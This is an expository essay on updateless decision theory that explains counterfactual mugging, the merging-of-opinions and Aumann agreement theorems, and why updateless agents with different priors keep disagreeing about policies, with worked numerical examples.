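# Persistent disagreement among updateless agents with different priors

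## Choosing a whole policy from a fixed prior

In decision theory, two agents with the same goals can see the same evidence, give the same probability to every future event, and still choose differently when they face the same decision. This happens when each agent ranks its possible courses of action by the probabilities it started with, and those probabilities differ. Shared evidence can bring their predictions closer together, but it doesn't change the starting probabilities or the rankings based on them.

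Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses, X and Y, is true. Agent A starts out giving X a probability of 0.9, and agent B starts out giving it 0.1. They agree about everything else, so once both learn for certain that X is true, their forecasts match. But if they are updateless agents, A still gives outcomes under X nine times the weight of outcomes under Y when it chooses a course of action, and B still does the reverse, although both know that Y is false. There is a serious case for choosing this way, even though it sounds stubborn, but explaining it requires a few definitions.

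### Priors, histories and policies

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to possible worlds before seeing any evidence. The agent can condition on evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each world by the probability of the evidence in that world, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*.

Suppose A and B make an observation that has probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if Y is true. For A, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.72 for X and 0.02 for Y, so its posterior on X is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. For B, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so its posterior on X is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Both have moved towards X, and B has moved further.

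In the standard method of making a decision, the agent calculates the expected utility of each available action and takes the action with the highest. Expected utility is the average of how much the agent values the possible outcomes, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An *updating agent* repeats this calculation at every decision. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a short explainer by AlephNeil, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, calls this method "naïve decision theory", though the method works well for most problems.

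A *history* is the sequence of observations and actions that leads to a decision. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every history an agent might face. An agent that may see a red light or a green one, and can stop or go in either case, has four policies: always stop, always go, stop on red only, and stop on green only. Each includes an instruction for the light the agent doesn't see, and these unused instructions are central to the subject.

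### The updateless rule

An *updateless agent* follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, whatever it has since observed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule as

π* = argmax over π of E_p(u | π* = π)

where p is the prior, u is utility, and π runs over all the policies available. For each policy the agent asks how well things would go, on average and by the lights of its prior, if that policy were its own. Then it adopts the best one. An updating agent would put its observations to the right of the bar as well, and would search over actions instead of policies. McAllister brings out the order of operations in a more formal write-up: as McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out, the agent first finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs by a calculation that does not depend on any input. When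 an input arrives, the agent only has to look up the entry.

The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post in which he asked what an AI's decision algorithm should output, given its own source code and everything it remembers. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). This first version correctly took expectations under the prior, but it mistakenly chose one action at a time instead of a whole policy.

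Demski and colleagues use an example about buttons to show what can go wrong when an agent chooses each action separately. You ask an agent to press red or green, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. An agent that chooses each press separately has to guess what it does in the other round. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red in that round, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. The same reasoning leads it to press red in the other round too, so it earns $5. An agent that compares whole pairs of presses picks green twice and earns $10.

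Dai made that repair in 2010 and named the result UDT 1.1, and the original became UDT 1.0. The rule above is UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic for any powerful agent, which could hardly settle its response to every possible situation in one enormous computation before it starts. Their objection is reasonable, but both versions take expectations under the prior, so the problem between A and B arises under either one. It is easier to see under UDT 1.1, which is the cleaner rule.

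### Counterfactual mugging

A thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) best separates the two kinds of agent. Omega, a being that is completely honest and can predict your choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. You first hear about any of this when Omega tells you that the coin landed heads and asks for the money. Nesov's original version has a $10,000 prize and the sides of the coin swapped.

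There are only two policies to compare.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value under the prior | Expected value after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent has conditioned on heads, so it uses the last column and refuses to pay. An updateless agent uses the column before it, where the expected value of paying is ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, so it pays. The updateless agent is not mistaken about how the coin landed. If offered an ordinary side bet on the result, it will bet on heads, just as the updating agent would.

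Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. On the figures in the table, it is better as long as Omega is more than ten percentage points likelier to predict payment from an agent that pays than from one that refuses. Before the toss, each percentage point adds $5 to the expected value of paying, and the fee subtracts $50.

The problem can arise without Omega. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example with two ordinary people. Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so an updating Alice lets it go, and a Bob who can foresee this steals. An updateless Alice carries out the threat. Her policy is a good one if people rarely steal from someone like that, since she will then seldom have to carry out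 the threat. Her prior determines how rarely she expects people to steal, and Bob's theft does not change that estimate.

The obvious objection to paying Omega, which Nesov raises in his own post, is that the coin has already landed, handing over the money will do no good, and the prize belongs to a branch of events that did not happen. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski separates this case from those in which updateless reasoning makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. In the mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, and the self that pays no longer believes they exist. Demski concedes that the claim of higher expected value here is "quite subjective" and "depends entirely on one's prior".

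I don't think defenders of paying can avoid that concession, and the whole subject depends on it. The $450 is an expected value under a fifty-fifty prior, so an agent that started out nearly sure of heads would follow the same rule and refuse.

Readers of the post soon illustrated the dependence on the prior by inventing No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. One of them imagined a box that holds No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, with a prize ten times the fee, as in the table. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent that opens the box and finds Omega still uses p to decide whether to pay.

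### Why an agent might be like this

The rule is attractive because it keeps an agent consistent over time. Before the toss, an updating agent that knew about the game would want to be bound to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses. After the coin lands heads, the same agent would want to get out of the contract. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it also has no incentive to modify itself.

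Whether an updating agent wants to commit can also depend on timing. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running the copy. An agent that counts only what its choice will cause, as causal decision theory prescribes, will commit before the scan. If the offer comes after the scan but before the toss, it will decline, because its choice can no longer affect the copy. Such reversals are a practical worry for people who design AI systems that might rewrite themselves or build successors, and the wiki's contributors give this as a reason to care about the theory.

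### Learning without changing the ranking

An updateless agent can respond to evidence and vary its actions, though the word "updateless" suggests otherwise. Its policy is a function of histories, so it can prescribe a different action for every observation, and a good policy usually does.

Dai illustrates this with an urn holding five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes scores each answer. The agent's policy is a function from the colours drawn so far to a stated probability. The function with the best average score over all possible orders of draws returns the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. It gives 1/2 before the first draw and 3/7 after red, red, white. An agent that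 conditioned on each draw would state the same probabilities, but the updateless agent only compares functions by their average score under the prior.

The match is no accident. The draws pay no attention to the agent's forecasts, and its score for a forecast depends only on that forecast and the next ball. The prior expected score of a policy is therefore a sum with one term for each history h:

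P(h) × (expected score at h, given h and the forecast made there)

The agent can maximise each term separately. The factor P(h) scales a term but does not affect which forecast is best within it, and an updating agent maximises exactly the expression left in the brackets, so the two agents act alike. In the mugging, the agent cannot maximise the terms separately, because the payoff on tails depends on what the policy prescribes for heads. It has to weigh one history against the other, and it uses their prior probabilities as the weights.

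That rate stays the same however much the agent learns. In an example from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), Omega returns a week after the first payment, makes the same request, and explains that it is using the same coin toss. The agent has known for a week how the coin landed, but its prior still gives heads and tails one half each, so the calculation gives the same result and the agent pays another $100.

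## How updating agents come to agree

Two theorems with different assumptions explain how updating agents come to agree. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that agents who watch the same evidence for long enough will make the same forecasts, even if they started with very different priors. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that agents who share a prior can't knowingly hold different posteriors, even if each has seen only a little evidence and they have seen different things. A and B have different priors, so only Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to them.

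### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if Y is true, and A and B both know this. Seeing one head is then the observation from the earlier example, which raised A's probability for X from 0.9 to about 0.97 and B's from 0.1 to about 0.31.

Longer runs of tosses are easier to follow in odds. An agent's odds for X are its probability for X divided by its probability for Y, so A starts at 9 and B at 1/9. When an agent conditions on evidence, it multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence under X divided by its probability under Y. A head multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a tail divides them by 4. An agent's odds after any run therefore depend only on its starting odds and how many more heads than tails came up.

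Suppose ten tosses produce eight heads and two tails, the average result if X is true. There are six more heads than tails, so both agents multiply their odds by 4⁶ = 4,096. A's odds rise to 36,864, a probability of about 0.99997, and B's rise to about 455, a probability of about 0.998.

| Lead of heads over tails | A's odds for X | B's odds for X | A's posterior | B's posterior | A's odds ÷ B's odds |
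|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 |
| 1 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 81 |
| 3 | 576 | 7.1 | 0.998 | 0.877 | 81 |
| 6 | 36,864 | 455 | 0.99997 | 0.998 | 81 |
| 10 | 9,437,184 | 116,508 | 0.9999999 | 0.99999 | 81 |

The last column never changes, for a simple reason. If L is the likelihood ratio of everything the agents have seen so far, then

A's odds ÷ B's odds = (9 × L) ÷ (1/9 × L) = 81

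and L cancels. It is the same number for both agents because they saw the same tosses and agree about how the coin behaves under each hypothesis. The 81 is the *prior odds ratio*, and no amount of shared evidence can move it. Since each head multiplies the odds by 4, and 81 lies between 4³ and 4⁴, B is always a little more than three heads behind A.

The posteriors converge anyway because odds of 455 and 36,864 both correspond to probabilities close to 1. The agents agree about Y only in that both give it a small probability. After the ten tosses, B's probability for Y is about 0.0022, roughly 81 times A's 0.000027.

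That is usually good enough for an updating agent, though A and B can still choose differently for a while when the stakes are large. Suppose an option pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if Y is true. It is worth accepting when the odds of X to Y are above 1,000. After the ten tosses, A accepts and B declines. One more head raises B's odds to about 1,820, so B accepts too.

### Merging of opinions

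Blackwell and Dubins proved a much more general result than this. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, gives a modern version. Two agents watch the same endless stream of observations, and their priors assign probabilities P and Q to the possible streams. The theorem's one condition is absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under P must also have probability zero under Q.

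After n observations, each agent conditions on what it has seen and has new probabilities for all future events. Let d_n be the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities for any one future event. By the theorem, d_n shrinks to zero with probability one according to Q. If neither prior rules out anything the other allows, both agents can be certain of this in advance. A and B meet that condition because each gives some probability to X and some to Y.

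Let Q be A's prior and P be B's. The proof uses the ratio Z_n, which is the probability Q gave to the first n tosses divided by the probability P gave to them. Before any tosses, Z is 1. A gave a first head probability 0.74 and B gave it 0.26, so a head raises Z to 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85 and a tail lowers it to 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35. B's expected value for Z after the first toss is therefore 0.26 × 2.85 + 0.74 × 0.35 = 1. At every later toss, too, B's expected next value of Z equals its present value. By a convergence theorem of Joseph Doob, a quantity with this property that never goes below zero must settle at some limit.

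Once Z has settled, the forecasts have to match. An agent's probability for a head on the next toss is its probability for the history with that head added, divided by its probability for the history without it. If A's probabilities for both of these are the same multiple of B's, the multiple cancels in the division. The exact version is

d_n = E_P(|Z_∞ − Z_n|, given the first n observations) ÷ (2 × Z_n)

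where Z_∞ is the limit and E_P is an average taken by P's probabilities. The top goes to zero as Z settles. The bottom goes to a positive number, because Q gives probability zero to the streams on which the limit is zero. So d_n goes to zero.

The limit of Z need not be 1. For A and B it is 9 if X is true, since A's prior on X was 0.9 and B's was 0.1, and it is 1/9 if Y is true. After eight heads in ten tosses, Z is already 8.98. If X is true, A's prior will keep giving the actual history about nine times the probability that B's does, however many more tosses follow. The two limits differ by a factor of 81, which is again the prior odds ratio. The original disagreement remains as a constant factor in Z, but updating agents stop noticing it because conditioning divides it out.

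The agents are not guaranteed to agree if both hypotheses are false. Suppose the coin is fair. The lead of heads over tails then returns to zero infinitely often, and each time it does, A is back at 0.9 and B is back at 0.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because both agents gave probability zero to the lead returning to zero infinitely often.

If only one prior meets the condition, the agents can disagree about whether they will ever agree. In QuantEcon's example, one agent thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value below one half, and another thinks it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The first agent is certain that their forecasts will merge. The second gives merging a probability of one half, because if the coin favours heads, the first agent can never come to believe it. If two agents are each certain of a different value, 0.30 and 0.75 in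 the lecture, their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart for ever.

Merging can also take a long time. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially expects heads about 11% of the time and an optimist who expects them about 89% of the time, each with a prior spread over all possible values. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities for some long-run event still differ by 23 points. In this model the long-run gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many. A and B converge much faster because they have only two hypotheses to tell apart. In some other set-ups, an observation can be expected to widen the gap before later ones close it.

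How long agents must update before they agree depends on their priors. Mailath and Samuelson (2019) show in *Learning under Diverse World Views* that for any finite sequence of beliefs there is a prior that would produce it, provided that good news is possible at each step exactly when bad news is. Even agents who share their evidence can remain far apart. If B had started with a prior of one in a billion on X, the ten tosses would have raised B's credence to only about four in a million, while A stood at 0.99997. The data swamp the prior in the limit, but you can infer very little from this about beliefs at any particular date.

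### Shared evidence read differently

In the coin example, the agents disagree about which hypothesis is true but agree about what each toss means. Updating agents who don't agree about what the evidence means can see the same evidence for ever and still disagree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, study agents who don't know how reliable their signals are.

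For the coin, suppose heads are the typical result under X and tails under Y, but the typical side comes up with an unknown frequency r, which could even be below one half. An endless run with 80% heads then fits X with r = 0.8 and Y with r = 0.2 equally well. Suppose also that both agents start out thinking values of r near 0.8 are four times as likely as values near 0.2. As the run gets longer, the factor by which it multiplies their odds for X approaches 4, the same factor as for a single head in the original example. A's posterior settles near 0.97 and B's near 0.31.

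Their forecasts of the next toss still merge, since both come to expect heads 80% of the time. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, this makes the result compatible with Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem is about future observations. Two agents can agree on all of those and still disagree about the state of the world that produces them. If the agents give some weight to every reliability from 0 to 1, they will fail to agree, and they are certain of this beforehand. They do agree if both are sure that the signals are right more often than wrong. If they are only nearly sure of a particular reliability, the outcome depends on how much probability they give to values far from it.

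A single report can have the same effect. The forum post *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* takes an example from E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook, in which a Mr N goes on television to claim that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers both start with probability 0.9 that the drug is safe. The one who trusts Mr N drops to 0.083, and the one who thinks he would make the claim whether or not it was true stays at 0.899. After the broadcast, their odds differ by a factor of 99. The ratio of 81 between A and B stays constant only because they interpret every toss the same way.

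### Agreement with a common prior

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have a *common prior*, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A common prior means that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Their posteriors are common knowledge when each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem doesn't require a long run of evidence or shared observations.

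The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the proof in a few lines. An agent's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, each holding the states that the agent can't tell apart. Let M be the smallest set of states that the two agents commonly know to contain the true one. M is made up of whole cells of the first agent and also of whole cells of the second.

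Suppose the first agent's posterior for some event E is commonly known to be q₁. Then it has to be q₁ in every one of that agent's cells inside M, or the other agent couldn't be sure of it. If an agent would say 30% whichever of three test results it had seen, then the probability of E given only that it saw one of the three is 30% as well. The same averaging over all the cells in M gives

μ(E given M) = q₁

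where μ is the prior. The second agent's cells also fill M, so the same averaging gives μ(E given M) = q₂. The left-hand sides are the same number, so q₁ = q₂.

That last step depends on the common prior. If the agents have different priors μ_A and μ_B, the averaging still works for each of them, but the two results need not be equal. For example, after the ten shared tosses, it can be common knowledge between A and B that A's posterior is 0.99997 and B's is 0.998, even though neither has made a mistake or seen anything the other missed. Before the first toss, their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 could also have been common knowledge.

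*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof that the theorem's famous one-sentence statement leaves out. Two of them are common knowledge of which prior the agents share and common knowledge that each agent updates by conditioning on it. An agent that suspects the other of reasoning badly can attribute an unexpected probability to that reasoning instead of to evidence, and it may be right to keep its own probability.

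Economists routinely assume a common prior, as Aumann did again in his 1987 account of equilibrium in games. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the usual defence is that experience will already have brought people's views together. Merging lends that defence some support in the case of forecasts, but it can't give agents the same prior, because their priors differed at the start and the ratio between them remains.

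### Announcing posteriors

Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents' posteriors are common knowledge and does not explain how they become so. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a procedure by which this can happen. Two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current probabilities for an event, and each conditions on what the other's announcement reveals. If each agent's information divides the possible states into finitely many cells, they reach the same posterior after finitely many announcements.

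In Aumann's example, two people think that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know of one head and one tail, so they agree on 1/2 after a single exchange.

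An exchange can take much longer than that, and the number of rounds can be arbitrarily large. In the examples that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct, both agents repeat the same conflicting numbers until the last step, when they suddenly agree. Each repeated number still rules out some of the things that the agent announcing it might have seen. Mailath and Samuelson show with an example that the exchange may never end if there are infinitely many possible states.

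Two agents can agree on a probability without learning everything the other knows. The forum post *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example with two fair dice. Alice and Bob each roll one in private and want the probability that the results match. Whatever they roll, both say 1/6, so they agree at once and learn nothing about each other's roll. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the results match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. If the dice were slightly unfair, so that each roll led to a slightly different probability, the announcements would reveal the rolls.

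Agents can also start with the same probability and both move away from it. In another example from the post, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. It is tossed twice, and each of two people sees one toss picked at random, without knowing whether the other saw the same one. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this, the other learns that the first person also saw heads, possibly on the other toss, and moves to about 94%. The first person then does the same. Compromise would have left both at 90%, so the example shows that the agents are treating announcements as evidence, not bargaining.

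When A and B go through the same exchange with their different priors, they still disagree afterwards. Suppose each knows the other's prior, and A privately sees a head and B a tail. A's odds for X go from 9 to 36, so it announces a probability of 0.973. B's odds go from 1/9 to 1/36, so it announces 0.027. Each can work out the other's toss from these numbers. The head and the tail cancel, so once they have pooled all their evidence, A returns to 0.9 and B to 0.1.

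To get any closer, one agent would have to treat the other's prior as a reason to change its own. Acemoglu and colleagues explicitly assume that their agents don't do this. However, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the origins of agents' priors limit how far those priors can reasonably differ.

### What an updateless agent leaves out

An updateless agent can also condition on the tosses, announce the result, work out what the other agent must have seen, and revise its forecast. After the ten tosses, updateless versions of A and B would give the same posteriors as updating versions, 0.99997 and 0.998, and would accept the same ordinary side bets. They differ from updating agents in how they use these posteriors.

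Merging works because conditioning divides by the probability of the observed history, which cancels the factor of 9 between A and B. An updateless agent skips this division and ranks policies under its prior, so d₀, the distance between the two priors, remains the relevant gap however many tosses the agents have seen. For A and B, d₀ is 0.8.

If two agents have the same goals and payoffs run from 0 to 1, their expected payoffs for the same option can't differ by more than the largest gap between their probabilities. After the ten tosses that gap is about 0.002, so updating agents nearly agree on the value of every option. Updateless agents evaluate a policy by their priors, so their expected payoffs can differ by as much as 0.8. For example, a policy with a payoff of 1 if X is true and 0 if Y is true has an expected payoff of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B on the first day, and these values are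 the same on the thousandth day.

Two updateless agents with the same prior, goals and set of policies will choose the same policy, apart from ties, even if they have never spoken to each other, so they don't need Aumann's theorem to agree. Private observations don't change this. If one has seen a red light and the other a green one, they look up different entries in the same policy. Updating agents with a common prior, by contrast, may disagree about what to do until they have shared what they know.

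Aumann's theorem doesn't apply without a common prior, and exchanging announcements doesn't make the agents agree on policies. If A and B revealed every toss that either had seen, each revelation would change their forecasts but not their rankings of policies. Each agent can calculate the other's ranking from the other's prior, so the difference between the rankings can be common knowledge without either agent having made an error.

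Updateless agents with different priors can still act alike. In problems like Dai's urn, where the payoff in each history depends only on what the agent does there, each acts just as an updating agent with its prior would. Two updateless forecasters with different priors over a coin's bias, scored separately on every toss, would state nearly the same probability of heads after seeing enough tosses.

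## What updateless agents with different priors go on disagreeing about

Updateless agents with different priors go on disagreeing only about decisions with *cross-branch dependence*, in which the payoff in one history depends on what the agent would do in another.

### Decisions that stay within one history

An ordinary bet has no such dependence, so A and B judge it by their posteriors, as updating agents do, though they can still disagree about it for a while. If a bet gains $1 when X is true and loses $s when Y is true, they disagree whenever s lies between their odds for X. The top of that range is always 81 times the bottom, but the range moves with the tosses. It runs from 0.11 to 9 before the first toss, and from 455 to 36,864 once heads lead by six. If X is true, any particular bet eventually falls below the range, and the agents disagree only about increasingly lopsided bets.

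### A predictor who asks for $100

Now suppose that A and B have both learned for certain that X is true. A reliable predictor asks each of them for $100. Had Y been true, the predictor would have given $500 to any agent that would pay in the situation A and B are now in. Under their priors, paying is worth

for A: 0.9 × (−$100) + 0.1 × $500 = −$40

for B: 0.1 × (−$100) + 0.9 × $500 = +$440

So A refuses and B pays. They agree that X is true, that the $500 will never arrive, and that the predictor is reliable. Updating agents with the same two priors would both assign X probability 1, value paying at −$100, and refuse.

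An updateless agent pays when the prize divided by the fee is larger than its prior odds for X, which are 9 for A and 1/9 for B. Their different priors therefore lead to different choices only when the prize is between 1/9 and 9 times the fee.

| Prize if Y had been true | Value of paying for A | Value of paying for B | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$89 | −$1 | Both refuse |
| $50 | −$85 | +$35 | Only B pays |
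| $500 | −$40 | +$440 | Only B pays |
| $1,000 | +$10 | +$890 | Both pay |

They disagree about any prize between about $11 and $900. The top of this range is again 81 times the bottom, but this range never moves, because the calculation doesn't use posteriors.

The earlier example of Alice and Bob can have the same structure without a supernatural predictor. Let X be the hypothesis that Bob will steal regardless of what Alice threatens, and Y the hypothesis that he steals only if he foresees no revenge. The theft costs Alice $500 and revenge costs her $100. A policy of revenge loses $100 if X is true and saves $500 if Y is true, compared with letting thefts go. If Bob steals even though he knows Alice will take revenge, he has shown that X is true. An updateless Alice with B's prior takes revenge anyway, and one with A's prior never adopts the policy.

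### Evidence can widen the gap

The predictor could also act on ordinary evidence, such as a flip of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 under X and 0.2 under Y. Suppose it asks for $100 after one head, and would have paid $500 after one tail. A gave heads a probability of 0.74 and tails 0.26, so it values paying at 0.26 × $500 − 0.74 × $100 = +$56. B values it at +$344, so both pay.

Suppose the predictor waits for two tosses. It asks for payment after two heads and would have paid after two tails. A's prior probabilities for these histories are 0.58 and 0.10, so it values paying at $50 − $58 = −$8 and refuses. B values it at +$280 and still pays. They agreed about the first offer but disagree about this one, even though the second head brought their forecasts closer together. It raised A's posterior for X from 0.973 to 0.993 and B's from 0.308 to 0.64.

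As A and B learn more about which hypothesis is true, they disagree more about how much one history should give up for the other. A single toss is weak evidence, so both hypotheses contribute a good deal to the probability of each result. With a longer run of heads or tails, nearly all of that probability comes from one hypothesis. The prize A needs for each dollar it pays rises from $2.85 after one head to $5.80 after two, and approaches $9 if the heads continue. The prize B needs falls from 35 cents to 17 cents and approaches 11 cents.

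### Paying every week

Demski's repeated mugging shows how much money an agent can lose this way. In the version in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent asks Omega on the third visit how often it will come back. Omega answers that it will come every week for ever, and that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have handed over $100. Demski points out that an updateless agent that pays once should always pay, because choosing between "always pay" and "never pay" is the original choice on a larger scale.

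The predictor with the $500 prize can also visit every week. B then pays $5,200 in the first year and $52,000 over ten years, for a prize it knows it will never get. Under B's prior, each payment still adds $440 to the expected value of the policy, so A, which never pays, gives up $440 a week. Under A's prior, B gives up $40 a week. If the predictor never stops visiting and B doesn't discount the future, there is no upper limit on the money B pays.

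Demski expects many readers to become uneasy by about the hundredth week, when the branch with the prize no longer seems very real. But repetition adds little to the argument, because someone who thinks the hundredth payment is foolish has the same reason to refuse the first. One commenter compared the example to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Dai replied that he was content with what the theory prescribes. In the same discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already agree with him.

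Repetition does matter if the agent does not value money linearly. Demski sketches a case in which the two branches bargain instead of adding up their gains. The agent starts with $500, Omega makes five offers, and the aim is to maximise the product of the agent's final wealth in the two branches. The agent does best by paying twice, which leaves $20,500 in one branch and $300 in the other. A third payment would lower the product from 6.15 million to 6.1 million.

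### Hypotheses that still count after the evidence refutes them

The predictor's offer concerns X and Y, which A and B already disagree about, but cross-branch dependence can also bring in hypotheses that seem unrelated to the decision. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave a 50% chance to waking up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. The agent wakes up on Earth, meets Omega, and refuses to pay, because refusing on Earth is part of the policy that the lizards would have rewarded.

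With the payoffs from the first counterfactual mugging, paying on Earth is worth $450 under the prior. An agent that gave Lizard World a 50% chance refuses if the lizards' reward is above $450. An agent that gave it a 1% chance refuses only if the reward is above $44,550. For any reward between those amounts, the two agents would act differently every time Omega appeared, even though both know they are on Earth.

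Dai objected that updating agents have a similar problem, since an agent might give a high prior to a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that the problem is significantly worse for updateless agents. An updating agent drops Lizard World as soon as it finds itself on Earth, though it may never see evidence in this life that bears on the afterlife. Another commenter suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards would cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger, but he doubted that everything would cancel. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that lizards would govern everything an agent does. It is a weaker reason to expect two agents to agree, because they would need to weight lizard worlds and their opposites in the same proportions.

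### The same disagreement as a difference in values

All of this sounds like a disagreement about probabilities, but the same choices can come from agents who share a prior and have different values. Let V_X be the expected payoff of a policy if X is true, and V_Y its expected payoff if Y is true. A ranks policies by 0.9 V_X + 0.1 V_Y, and

0.9 V_X + 0.1 V_Y = 0.5 × (1.8 V_X) + 0.5 × (0.2 V_Y)

The right-hand side describes an agent that thinks X and Y equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if X is true. It ranks every policy exactly as A does. An agent with the same fifty-fifty prior and the two factors swapped ranks policies as B does. In general, an agent with prior p and utility u can use another prior q instead if it rescales its utility in each possible world w:

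u′(w) = u(w) × p(w) ÷ q(w)

There is no special reason for the agents to share the fifty-fifty prior. They could both use B's prior instead, in which case A would care 81 times as much about a dollar under X as about a dollar under Y. Ordinary bets don't show which prior to share either. After one head, an agent with a fifty-fifty prior has odds of 4 for X. Multiplying by 9 for the extra care gives 36, the same odds at which A would bet.

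Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth much more to her if he recovered and she could spend it with him. In *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), an observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way concludes from her choices that she thinks recovery is 90% likely. A 10% chance is odds of 1/9 and a 90% chance is odds of 9, so her choices fit a 10% belief if money is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded the standard method of inferring probabilities from choices, admitted in letters to Aumann that the problem was "serious".

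### Where the rewriting fails

The rewriting works only under two conditions. The first is that the priors rule out the same worlds. If q gives a world zero probability and p doesn't, the formula divides by zero, and no amount of extra caring can restore that world to the sum. If p gives a world zero probability and q doesn't, the factor is zero, and the rewritten agent doesn't care at all what happens in that world. An agent that had always been certain of X could not have A's preferences under any rescaling, since it would give no weight to the $500.

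The second condition is that the agents must agree about how other agents' choices depend on their own. In the original mugging, with a fair coin, a $100 fee and a $1,000 prize, agents C and D both give heads and tails a probability of one half. Agent C believes that Omega bases the prize on C's actual policy, so it values paying at +$450. Agent D believes that Omega awards the prize at random whatever D does, so it expects paying to lose $50 on average. No single weighting of heads and tails fits everything D does. D's refusal to pay would make sense if D shared C's beliefs and placed no value on money when the coin lands tails, but D would accept an ordinary side bet on tails.

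C and D can sometimes avoid this by describing the worlds in more detail. If one world contains an Omega that reads policies and another contains an Omega that guesses, and each agent gives some probability to both, they again disagree about the weights of worlds, and rescaling works. That leaves cases where the agents agree on the full description of a world but disagree about what their choice implies within it, such as how closely a similar agent's decision tracks their own. Dai lists this among the unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out such correlations mathematically, which people can't do.

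### Whether there is a belief to find

When both conditions hold, we can't tell from choices among policies alone whether A and B differ in belief or in value, but there may still be a difference. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that two descriptions of an agent can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Someone who is pessimistic about her husband's chances is in a different state of mind from someone who is optimistic, even if they make the same bets.

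Tsakas proposes a way to find out which state of mind the woman is in. Suppose her husband is in a trial and has a 50% chance of getting a placebo instead of an experimental drug. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. Her bets on whether he took the placebo, conditional on whether he recovers, therefore reveal her beliefs directly.

Suppose she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo and a 30% chance on the drug. Her bets will show a probability of 25% that he took the placebo if he recovers, and 56.25% if he doesn't. These average to the announced 50% only if she gives recovery a 20% chance overall. The probability that he both recovers and took the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and dividing by the 0.5 probability that he took the placebo gives back her 10% chance of recovery on it.

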